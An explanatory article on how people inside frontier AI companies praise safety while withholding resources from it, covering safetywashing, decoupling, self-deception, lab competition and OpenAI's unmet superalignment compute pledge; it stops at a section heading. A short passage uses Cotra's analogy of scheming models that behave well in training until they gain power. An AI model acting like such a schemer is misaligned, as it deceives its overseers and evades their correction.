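# Safety language used against safety work inside AI companies

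## What is meant by using the language of safety against safety work?

Using the language of safety against safety work means speaking in favour of AI safety while making decisions that weaken it. AI safety is research and practice aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The companies that build the most powerful AI systems employ people to do this work, publish promises about it and mention it often. The main ways of weakening it are withholding the resources it needs, relabelling other research as safety research, and avoiding or weakening the checks that could stop a risky product.

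The people in a position to use safety language against safety work are usually operators, people who get things done inside an organisation by managing people, budgets and messages. Here, "operator" refers only to those whose decisions about safety don't match what they say about it. The definition leaves motives aside because, unlike speeches, budgets and minutes, they mostly leave no record. It excludes a director who calls safety research a waste of money and then cuts it, because that director misleads nobody, though the cut may do a great deal of damage. It also excludes a director who closes a failing safety project, says why, and moves its staff to a better one.

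Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because a trial and long investigations opened its records. Other companies' records have stayed largely closed, so the lack of similar stories about them is weak evidence that they behaved better.

### What safety work consists of

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. The word "lab" is slightly flattering because, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out, these are businesses with profit motives and close ties to some of the world's richest corporations. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side, and that staying insulated is probably harder now.

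Engineers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line. They feed a network of adjustable numbers one example after another, score its answers, and nudge the numbers towards higher scores. Capabilities research aims to make the resulting system able to do more. Alignment research aims to make it pursue what its developers and users intend. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, uses an imaginary object called a thneeb to show how a system can gain capability without pursuing what its developers intend. Suppose every thneeb in the training pictures has the same shape and is also red. A network can score perfectly by learning either the shape or the colour, and Cotra reports that networks usually learn the colour. Engineers can't tell from the score alone which rule the network has learned. This hardly matters for thneebs, but a high score for the wrong reason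 could be dangerous in a system that runs a company's finances or designs drugs.

The line between the two kinds of research is unclear even when everyone is honest. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is closer to what its users intend, and it also sells better. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly) falls on this line. An operator can exploit the ambiguity. For example, a research director who wants a model that carries out long tasks for paying customers might name the project "alignment", on the ground that customers intend their tasks to get done, and count its forty engineers in the company's annual safety report. The company would then appear to employ forty more safety researchers, although nobody's work had changed.

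How companies label this work matters outside the company too, because governments have begun to treat the balance between safety and capabilities work as a policy question. Singapore convened researchers in May 2026 to drive investment in safety research "so that it keeps pace" with capabilities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Nobody can judge whether safety research is keeping pace if companies label capabilities work as safety work, or the reverse.

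The term "safety team" covers several jobs. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes some of them in *What just happened?* (2026). Alignment researchers at both companies looked for ways people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A separate group at OpenAI, Safety Systems, built the guardrails and monitoring around OpenAI's products. Other teams test new models for dangerous abilities. Keeping a chatbot from producing abuse and finding out whether a future system would deceive its makers are very different problems, so the size of a "safety" department may be a poor guide to how many people work on the second.

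All these teams need compute, the computing power available for training, running and studying models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would need nearly four months to do that many. Safety researchers rarely need as much compute, but they have to run a model many times to learn how it behaves, and often have to retrain it to test a fix.

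Compute is their scarcest resource because other uses compete for every chip. A company can hire ten more researchers without taking them from anyone, but the number of chips it has this month is fixed, so any time used on them is unavailable for the next model or paying customers. This competition continues despite enormous spending. Ngo cites a comparison in which the capital expenditure of five technology companies exceeds global investment in oil and natural gas production.

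A company can withhold resources from safety work without doing anything dramatic. For example, a vice-president might tell the whole staff that safety is the company's highest duty and promise the alignment team a tenth of the company's chips. Each time the team asks for its share, a product launch takes priority, and after a year the team has received only a fiftieth. The vice-president never cancelled anything and still tells the staff that safety is the company's highest duty.

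Most of the checks that an operator might avoid are written down in a safety framework, a company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given danger levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Most of them work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice enough help to make a known biological weapon, and tests its models for it. When a model is close to having that capability, the company must protect the model's files against theft and add safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards are not ready, it must hold the model back. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

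The companies write these rules and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, and a new version can be stricter or laxer than the last. An operator can also get around the rules without changing the text. Imagine a head of product who praises the company's review board at a conference. The rules require a full review of every "new model". The next release is larger than the last and has new capabilities, but the head of product files it as an update, which doesn't need a review.

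### The word "safetywashing"

Safetywashing is the usual term for presenting a project, product or company as better for AI safety than it is. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which environmentalists use for companies that exaggerate how green they are. Edward Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, traces the related term "ethics-washing" to the same origin and thinks most people now know that term.

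Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2022, in a post titled *Safetywashing*. Scholl had searched LessWrong and Google beforehand and found little, but others may have used the word earlier. A commenter called jacquesthibs later recalled hearing it a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. One person's memory is weak evidence for a date, but the word is an obvious coinage, and several people could easily have come up with it independently.

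Scholl's post starts with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. The oil company Chevron owns it and reportedly spends little on its upkeep but many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl takes the figures from a book hostile to Chevron and warns that they might mislead, though the preserve and the advertisements do exist. The post is fairly generous to greenwashers. Scholl thinks hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. Scholl predicts that as AI alignment attracts more money and attention, more people will gain by making their projects look like alignment.

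The post's AI example is a new company that wanted to train models to use every API in the world (an API lets one program operate another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl does not name the company, but the description fits Adept, whose chief executive, David Luan, announced at its launch that it was training a model "to use every software tool and API that people use today". Adept presented the product as a practical path to general intelligence that keeps people in control. Scholl understood the safety argument to be that the product would gather feedback about what people want, which would help alignment. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted to having read only the website and spoken to nobody who worked there.

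Two years later, Amazon hired Luan and four other co-founders for its artificial general intelligence group and arranged to license Adept's technology, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). The deal shows that the work had value as capabilities research, but not whether the founders believed their safety argument in 2022.

In the discussion under the post, Scholl describes something closer to how an operator behaves. An organisation's leaders pay lip service to safety, give it a small fraction of their attention and resources, and push the state of the art forward, and newcomers conclude that working on capabilities there must somehow help. Another commenter, jimrandomh, expected the practice to work on politicians and the public, and also to help some capabilities researchers live with what they do, which would make an organisation's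 own staff part of the audience for its safety talk.

Six months after Scholl, Lizka Vaintrob independently described the same idea in more detail in *Beware safety-washing* (2023). In Vaintrob's list of tactics, a company might pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or use "safety" to mean that a chatbot is unbiased and polite. It might also start a safety team and show it off in the media "but not give it a lot of power", which is close to the vice-president's method above.

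*Beware safety-washing* lists four harms. The first is confusion, as words lose their meaning and people lose sight of what matters. The second is accidental harm, when someone who wants to help takes a job at a harmful company or invests in it. The third is false security, which makes people prepare less for dangers that remain. The fourth is that a company that can earn public approval with a label has less reason to do actual safety work. In the post, Vaintrob disclaims expertise, argues by analogy with climate campaigns and "humane" meat labels, and offers no measurements from AI companies. The fourth harm seems to merit the most attention here, since it would persist even if every expert saw through the label, as long as customers and legislators did not.

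A commenter under Vaintrob's post objected that one can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so the word could become "a bludgeon" against anyone who favours a different one. In the commenter's view, a researcher might consider the danger of human extinction far-fetched, work on biased or unreliable systems instead, and properly call that AI safety. Vaintrob agreed that this was a good point. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, raises the same problem with the definition of the term. It argues that the definition AI safety researchers believe they use differs from the one they apply in practice. Work on algorithmic bias and misinformation is among the topics at issue.

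The objection is a good reason to compare people's decisions with their own words rather than with the research a critic prefers. If the sceptical researcher promises work on bias and delivers it, their words and decisions match, even if others disagree with the choice. The objection also shows why "safetywashing" is too narrow a name for the subject. A company can exaggerate its virtue in an advertisement without taking any chips from its safety team, and a manager can use private assurances that outsiders never hear to withhold resources from that team.

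### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Very different people can show the same gap, and the most useful way to sort them was first applied to AI models. Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants are saints, who sincerely want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now. Others are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes and will behave perfectly until they have it. All three can pass any interview the child is likely to devise. Cotra argues that people who train a powerful model by rewarding good behaviour are in the child's position, because all three kinds of model would behave well during training.

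In 2026 Ngo applied the scheme to people, treating it as a spectrum from full sincerity to full scheming. He argues that sycophancy in people is mostly a flinch away from criticising or contradicting the powerful, or even from feeling cynical about them. His best evidence comes from rereading an old forum post about the alignment community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He found that he had strongly downvoted it, he thinks out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. No one had to order that vote, and it involved no lie. His account of other people's motives is less certain, because he openly infers them rather than treating what people say about them as authoritative.

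Why a company broke a safety promise may not matter at all to the people who depend on safety work. If the alignment team gets a fiftieth of the chips instead of the promised tenth, the same tests go undone whether the vice-president misread the schedule, could not face telling the chief executive that the launch must wait, or never meant to keep the promise.

The remedies differ. Information can help sincere people who have made a mistake. MathiasKB, a commenter under Scholl's post, left a well-paid job for a traineeship on AI policy in the European Parliament, and then saw, without being threatened, that the real aim had been to do something that looked like a contribution to safety. Information may achieve little for those who drift towards what powerful colleagues approve of, because they often have the figures already. They need to be able to say unwelcome things without suffering for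 it, and that depends on how their superiors treat the first person who tries.

Better information can backfire against people who deceive knowingly, because it shows them what to hide. The remaining remedies are outside checks and penalties, which require the law to account for a speaker's state of mind. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If executives believed a claim only because no one cared to question it, their statement might be in good faith but still not reasonable.

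## Why would people who talk about safety weaken it?

Among other benefits, talking about safety helps a company recruit. Some of the researchers a frontier lab most wants to hire worry about what advanced AI might do and would rather work for people who share that worry. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that several alignment researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a project to let a language model browse the internet, apparently because they had heard that a model that could look things up would be more honest.

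Safety talk can also keep people from leaving. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, formed to work out how to align AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, has called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". His remark doesn't show why OpenAI made the pledge, which could have persuaded researchers to stay even if it was sincere.

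Leaders have good reason to care what their staff think, because staff can act together. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe one such case.

Technology companies also respond to pressure from outsiders. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how, when public trust fell and Congress called their executives to testify, the companies published ethical principles, hired social scientists and released tools for checking whether software treats people fairly.

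If these rewards were the whole explanation, leaders would talk about safety more when their lab was hiring or a legislature was drafting a bill, and less when researchers became easy to replace or politicians lost interest. A sincere leader would talk about safety about as much even when the lab had nothing to gain from it.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

These rewards lead people to talk about safety, but the talk is a poor guide to what they do because insincere people can give it as easily as sincere ones. Suppose that sounding committed to safety brings the head of any lab a benefit of 10, through easier hiring and friendlier regulators, and that giving the speech takes effort equal to 1. Sincere and insincere leaders both gain 9 overall, so they all give the speech. If half of them are sincere, someone who has heard every speech still has only a 50% chance of picking a sincere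 leader.

Suppose a leader can also permanently give a tenth of the lab's chips to an outside safety institute, and that those chips would have earned 12 in sales. An insincere leader who gives them away loses the full 12. A sincere leader values the institute's research at 7, so loses only 5. The reward is still 10, so the sincere leader comes out 5 ahead and the insincere one 2 behind. Only the sincere leader will make the gift, so the audience can infer sincerity from it. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

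The signal works only while the reward is between 5 and 12. If public concern about AI grew until a reputation for safety was worth 15, the insincere leader would gain 3 by giving up the chips, and observers could no longer use the gift to tell the two leaders apart. If the reward fell to 4, even the sincere leader would lose 1 by giving them up. So an act that was once good evidence of commitment may become poor evidence as more people care about AI safety.

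A company that makes a promise about the future gets the reward at once and bears most of the burden later. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the superalignment pledge "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", although he was deeply sceptical of the team's research plan. His reaction was reasonable because the pledge included a quantity of compute that someone could in principle check, but OpenAI got the credit before the team had used that compute.

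Whether a false promise benefits an insincere leader depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the leader gains 9 from the promise and would lose 20 in reputation if exposed. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected loss is 2, which leaves the leader 7 ahead. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 45 percent for the leader to expect a net loss, and outsiders can rarely see how a lab divides its compute.

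Leaders who think this way would probably prefer commitments that are vague, easy to revoke or hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that companies' safety frameworks contain discretionary language and that some commitments changed over time. By itself this is weak evidence of insincerity, because an honest company that doesn't know what next year's models will be like would also want some discretion.

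### Decoupling

Sociologists have an older explanation that doesn't require anyone to plan a deception. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many of an organisation's departments, policies and procedures do little to coordinate the actual work, and that organisations adopt them largely because society regards them as proper. Having them brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they are effective. A university that hires a Nobel laureate may get research grants and brighter students, even though it gets less teaching for each dollar it spends. Meyer and Rowan also used safety as an example. Once safety and pollution became public issues, with their own professions and laws, organisations added programmes and specialists to match.

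These structures often get in the way of the work. An organisation that refused to adopt them would lose the support they bring. Admitting that they don't fit the work would also damage its standing, and promising to reform would concede that its present arrangements are no good. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations could avoid these problems by decoupling, or separating formal policy from daily practice. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't inspect it too closely. They also keep goals vague and play down data on results. Hospitals, for instance, count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure.

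Decoupling depends on good faith. Insiders assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and they avoid inspecting one another because an inspection would imply otherwise. Boards of trustees and accrediting agencies also tend to accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent" and think it may even be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best. For years, a lab's safety board could read every document carefully and be mentioned in the company's reports without anyone asking whether it had ever changed a release.

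Meyer and Rowan's readers had mostly looked for policies that organisations don't carry out. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that a gap between means and ends is now more common and more consequential: the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. This distinction matters a good deal for AI. Suppose a lab promises to test every model for a tendency to deceive its users. Never running the test would be a failure to carry out the policy. But the lab could also run the test on every model, on schedule, and leave users no safer because a deceptive model could easily pass.

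According to Ali and colleagues' summary, Bromley and Powell think this second failure is more likely where outcomes are hard to measure and where people inside the organisation champion an outside cause. AI safety meets both conditions. Outside pressure can also encourage the failure, because demands for transparency make it embarrassing to ignore a policy altogether. Bromley and Powell think that trying to monitor such work makes organisations more complex, keeps them in constant reform and often diverts resources from their main goals. A safety department could therefore grow and take on more work without improving safety.

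Ali and colleagues looked for decoupling in AI ethics work by interviewing 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They found very little open hostility. One interviewee, whom the study calls Kate, said that everybody she approached wanted to help. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that no one was antagonistic, but teams would say they had no time because they had to launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and the resources, and senior people had little reason to defend a delay. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of someone's launch.

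The way companies measured success made this worse. James, an intern at a company that made money by keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by making it less engaging. He doesn't think he saw any while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before. Dave, who had started the ethics work at a previous employer, left partly because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its launch, with no protection if he did.

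Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found that their 26 interviewees had often got companies to adopt review procedures, documentation and shared tools, but that these had limited influence on the direction of products. The interviewees had no authority over the products, so they argued that a change would help with regulation or improve quality. This worked for problems that were also legal risks or defects, but left out much of the rest. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, describes how responsibility can also disappear when several teams share it and nobody has a clearly defined role.

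These studies are the closest evidence available, but they are mostly about fairness and similar concerns at technology companies, not alignment teams at frontier labs. They also rely mainly on ethics workers' accounts of their own situation. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the people with the most to say may be missing.

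A more charitable reading of the same gap is that an engineer who ignores a principle may not have noticed that it applied. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. They argue that people's professions, roles and institutions affect which issues they recognise as ethical problems. Siva, a director who spoke to Ali and colleagues, might be an example. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and said ethical issues rarely came up there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

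If decoupling is the main cause, replacing the people in charge should make little difference, because their successors will face the same launch dates and targets. Companies should also have similar written policies but quite different practices, as Meyer and Rowan expected of organisations in the same industry. AI companies' written policies do seem similar, since METR found that most safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. Companies may also document more when they face more outside scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 49 percent and OpenAI 35 percent on governance, but only 25 percent to Microsoft and 21 percent to Amazon, which have much more established corporate governance. One of the three explanations it suggests is that companies with less capable models face less pressure to document how they manage risk.

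### Self-deception

Ngo's explanation is about how people reason when they want to do good. Many people in AI safety judge an action by its marginal impact, meaning the difference between what happens if they do it and what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so they have to imagine it, and they can do so in many plausible ways. An alignment researcher whose lab offers her a large raise to make its models better at writing code might reason that someone less careful would take the job if she refused, that the lab needs revenue to pay for safety research, and that a senior position would give her influence later. All of this could be true, but Ngo worries that the raise makes her dwell on the possibilities that favour accepting it.

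His main example is the "overhang" argument. Suppose that computer chips keep getting cheaper while AI research stands still. When research resumes, developers could use all the extra hardware at once, and capabilities might jump too suddenly for anyone to prepare. Some people concluded that it was safer to make progress early, while there was less hardware to exploit. The argument has some merit. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a version of it in defence of RLHF. He said that if researchers avoided the technique, people would underestimate AI for longer, and change would then be faster and more abrupt.

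Ngo objects that people made the same argument for speeding up almost everything, including algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other shortage would hold progress back later. If people rush to remove every shortage, eventually none will be left to slow progress. The simpler view is that doing work earlier leaves more time for further work.

Ngo also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware, and concluded that Altman had lied about his motives. The plan contradicts the argument, but Altman could also have changed his mind, or believed the argument without thinking it through.

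A commenter under Ngo's post compared this kind of reasoning to accounting fraud, because people take credit for the good effects of their work but assume the bad ones would have happened anyway. Ngo compares it to that of an investor who believes the market is in a bubble and plans to sell just before it bursts. Some investors manage this, but many more expect to, and their buying makes the bubble bigger.

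Colleagues might have pointed out the pattern, but Ngo says that politeness and fear of criticising powerful people stopped them. The alignment community had a strong norm of charity, so its members treated people who seemed to be doing harm as mistaken rather than self-interested. Many may have privately doubted a leader's motives, but as long as nobody said so, each person could suppose that the others had no doubts. Ngo says that, as a result, Altman and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, got the benefit of the doubt for years. A community that treats every disagreement as bad faith soon can't discuss anything, but charity leaves people poorly equipped to deal with someone who is acting in bad faith.

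The most interesting replies to Ngo accept most of this and doubt that people can do much better. One came from a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. It chose not to publish these ideas and continued its theoretical work. The researcher wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and thinks that pursuing the ideas might have made the group bigger and its members richer and better known. Instead, the group had trouble keeping staff and finding money, though its funding has improved since 2026.

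Daniel Kokotajlo is an awkward case for Ngo, who names him as one of the few clear examples of integrity. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left, and then warned about the risks, using the attention that former OpenAI researchers get. The Prague researcher points out that if Kokotajlo had been even more principled, he might never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him.

The same researcher doubts that most people can keep working against money and status for long. In this view, their beliefs usually change until the rewarded action seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligence doesn't prevent this because clever people come up with better justifications. Another commenter strongly disagreed. This person could probably earn ten times as much working on capabilities, but would rather not die, and has learned to treat the pull of status as a warning. Ngo replied that he is mainly writing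 for people who are close to being able to resist these incentives, and that a smaller community that gives credit for restraint would achieve more in the end. He may be right about a small research community, but a frontier lab with thousands of employees can't depend on finding exceptional people.

Private records are the best way to tell self-deception from deliberate deception. A leader who is lying will probably give different reasons in private messages than in public, at least some of the time, while a self-deceived leader will give the same reasons in both. A self-deceived leader's reasons may change from year to year, but they will keep leading to the conclusion that benefits the leader. Ngo's evidence is mostly memory and interpretation, so it makes self-deception plausible without showing how common it is.

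### Competition between labs

The Prague researcher would rather change the incentives than rely on self-sacrifice, and some of the strongest incentives on a lab come from its rivals. For example, suppose two labs can each spend two months on safety tests before releasing a model or skip them. If both run the tests, each lab scores 8. If both skip them, each scores 5, because customers trust neither product. If only one skips them, it wins the market and scores 10, while the other scores 2. Each lab scores higher by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and get 5 instead of 8.

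Caring about safety may not be enough to change this. If running the tests is worth an extra 1 to a sincere leader, skipping them still scores higher, by 10 to 9 or 5 to 3 depending on what the rival does. If it is worth an extra 4, the leader will run the tests whatever the rival does. But the lab will still lose customers to a rival that skips them, and its investors may look for a different leader.

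Sincere leaders also have an argument for keeping up with competitors. One commenter under Ngo's post wrote that even a lab with no commercial ambitions would have to match the most capable models to have much effect on safety. Ngo answers that the rivals were often people with the same worries. He expects that the team behind ChatGPT told themselves someone else would release such a product if they didn't. The people most likely to do so were other researchers who said they cared about alignment and justified their own work in the same way.

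Leaders who cut safety work only because of their rivals should want rules that bind everyone. In the example, a law that required the tests would raise both labs from 5 to 8. A leader who uses competition as an excuse would have less reason to support such a law, and would probably keep cutting safety work even if rivals slowed down. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said in September 2026 that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. On the same day, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Someone who feels trapped in a race would be likely to say what the chief scientist said, but the statement was also easy to make. Support for a specific law that would delay OpenAI's own models would be better evidence.

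Competition can't be the only cause, because companies under similar pressure behave differently. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unintentionally. Those pressures came from stakeholders rather than rivals, so the comparison with AI labs is loose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and predicts that adherence will vary between companies.

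## Did labs give safety teams the resources they promised?

OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team is the best-documented case of a lab promising resources to safety work, and people who worked on or near the team say most of those resources never came. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. They gave themselves four years to work out how to align it, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

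Their plan needed vast amounts of compute. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use that compute to scale up its work. They also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether their tests would catch them.

### What the team received

Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20%. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between those meetings, but the sources said that leaders routinely turned the superalignment team down. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others helped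 make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the shares they had already earned.

In December 2023, the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

After resigning in May 2024, Leike made the complaint under his own name, writing on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn describes them as favouring tests of models under development over theoretical work on more powerful future ones. Someone who sincerely held that view might give a team like superalignment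 less compute, though withdrawing the pledge first would have been more candid.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team had no one else with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. If they are right, the team may have lost chips because it had lost him. The sixth source said the shortage had been there from the start. If so, OpenAI was failing to deliver while the pledge was still new and Sutskever was still chief scientist.

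In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker, in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that the team had actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Tech Brew's summary of the article goes a little further and puts the team's whole share on the oldest hardware. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. In the quoted passages, OpenAI disputes the claim about hardware but doesn't give a different figure for the team's share.

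Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If accurate, this may be the most damaging detail in the story, because it implies that OpenAI could never have kept its promise. A company that was only short of chips for a quarter could make up the difference later. But this is one side's account of a private exchange, and it doesn't show when Murati came to this view or whether Altman shared it when OpenAI announced the pledge.

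The accounts are consistent across two years and two publications, but they may not be independent, because Kahn's six sources and The New Yorker's four could overlap. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing the team's quarterly allocations.

### What OpenAI says it promised

In July 2024 five senators asked Altman, in a US Senate letter (2024), whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was devoting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was still upholding the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than a single team, but he did not say how much compute those efforts had used. Altman repeated on X the next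 day that the commitment applied across the company, in a post that NDTV reproduced.

The 2023 announcement gives this reading some support. Leike and Sutskever called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. Most readers thought the 20% of compute was for the new team because the summary at the top of the announcement introduced both in the same sentence.

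The idea that the compute was for safety in general has less support. Leike and Sutskever wrote that it was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". They described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's work on making ChatGPT safer and on problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation. A year later, the company described the promise broadly enough to include all of this work.

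Kwon's letter is also hard to reconcile with Murati reportedly telling Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. If she was right, the commitment could still be on track in July 2024 only if it covered far more than the team's work, or if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later.

### How the wording decides whether OpenAI kept the pledge

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023. If a lab with 100 units of compute promises 20% of it to a safety team, it owes the team 20 units. If the lab later grows to 500 units, those 20 are only 4% of its compute. Team members who thought they had been promised a fifth of whatever the lab owned would expect 100 units and feel cheated when they got 20, even though the lab had kept its promise.

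OpenAI grew even faster than the lab in this example. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives its computing capacity, measured by electrical power, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was about 7% of the 2024 total and 2% of the 2025 total. Chips also improved, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the totals into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. On those estimates, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 20,000 chips, or just over 1% of the 2025 total.

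The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table shows what each schedule would mean for the lab with 100 units, where one unit is the use of 1% of the lab's original chips for a year.

| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
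|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

A team that received 2 units in the first year would be 18 short on the top schedule, 3 short on the middle one and 1 ahead on the bottom one. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team before its first year ended, so on the bottom schedule the team could not have shown that the company was behind. The company's four years run until July 2027.

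The New Yorker's figure can be compared only roughly with these schedules, because it is a share of the company's compute and not of the July 2023 total. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates, it had somewhat fewer than 200,000 H100-equivalents in May 2024, and 2% of that is fewer than 4,000. With the estimate for the end of 2023 as the base, the 5% schedule required 5,000 and the 20% schedule 20,000. The true base is uncertain because OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July than in December, which would lower both targets, but "secured" might also include chips it had ordered and not yet received. The team may therefore have come close to 5% a year, or even reached it, but it almost certainly got nowhere near 20%. All of Kahn's sources also said it got nowhere near 20% of the July 2023 total.

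Nearly everyone who repeated the pledge made it sound bigger. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. The senators and Bloomberg described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, with no date. Leike himself had left out the date in a tweet that said "20% of compute is not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Altman's 2024 post also left it out, though by then the difference the date made was the subject of a public dispute.

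Leike and Sutskever signed the announcement, though they had the most to lose from a vague promise, so the wording may not have been a deliberate way out for OpenAI's managers. The two may not have expected to need a contract with their own employer. The vagueness still helped OpenAI, which got credit for promising the larger amount and could later argue that it had promised only the smaller one.

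### The monitoring bill of 2026

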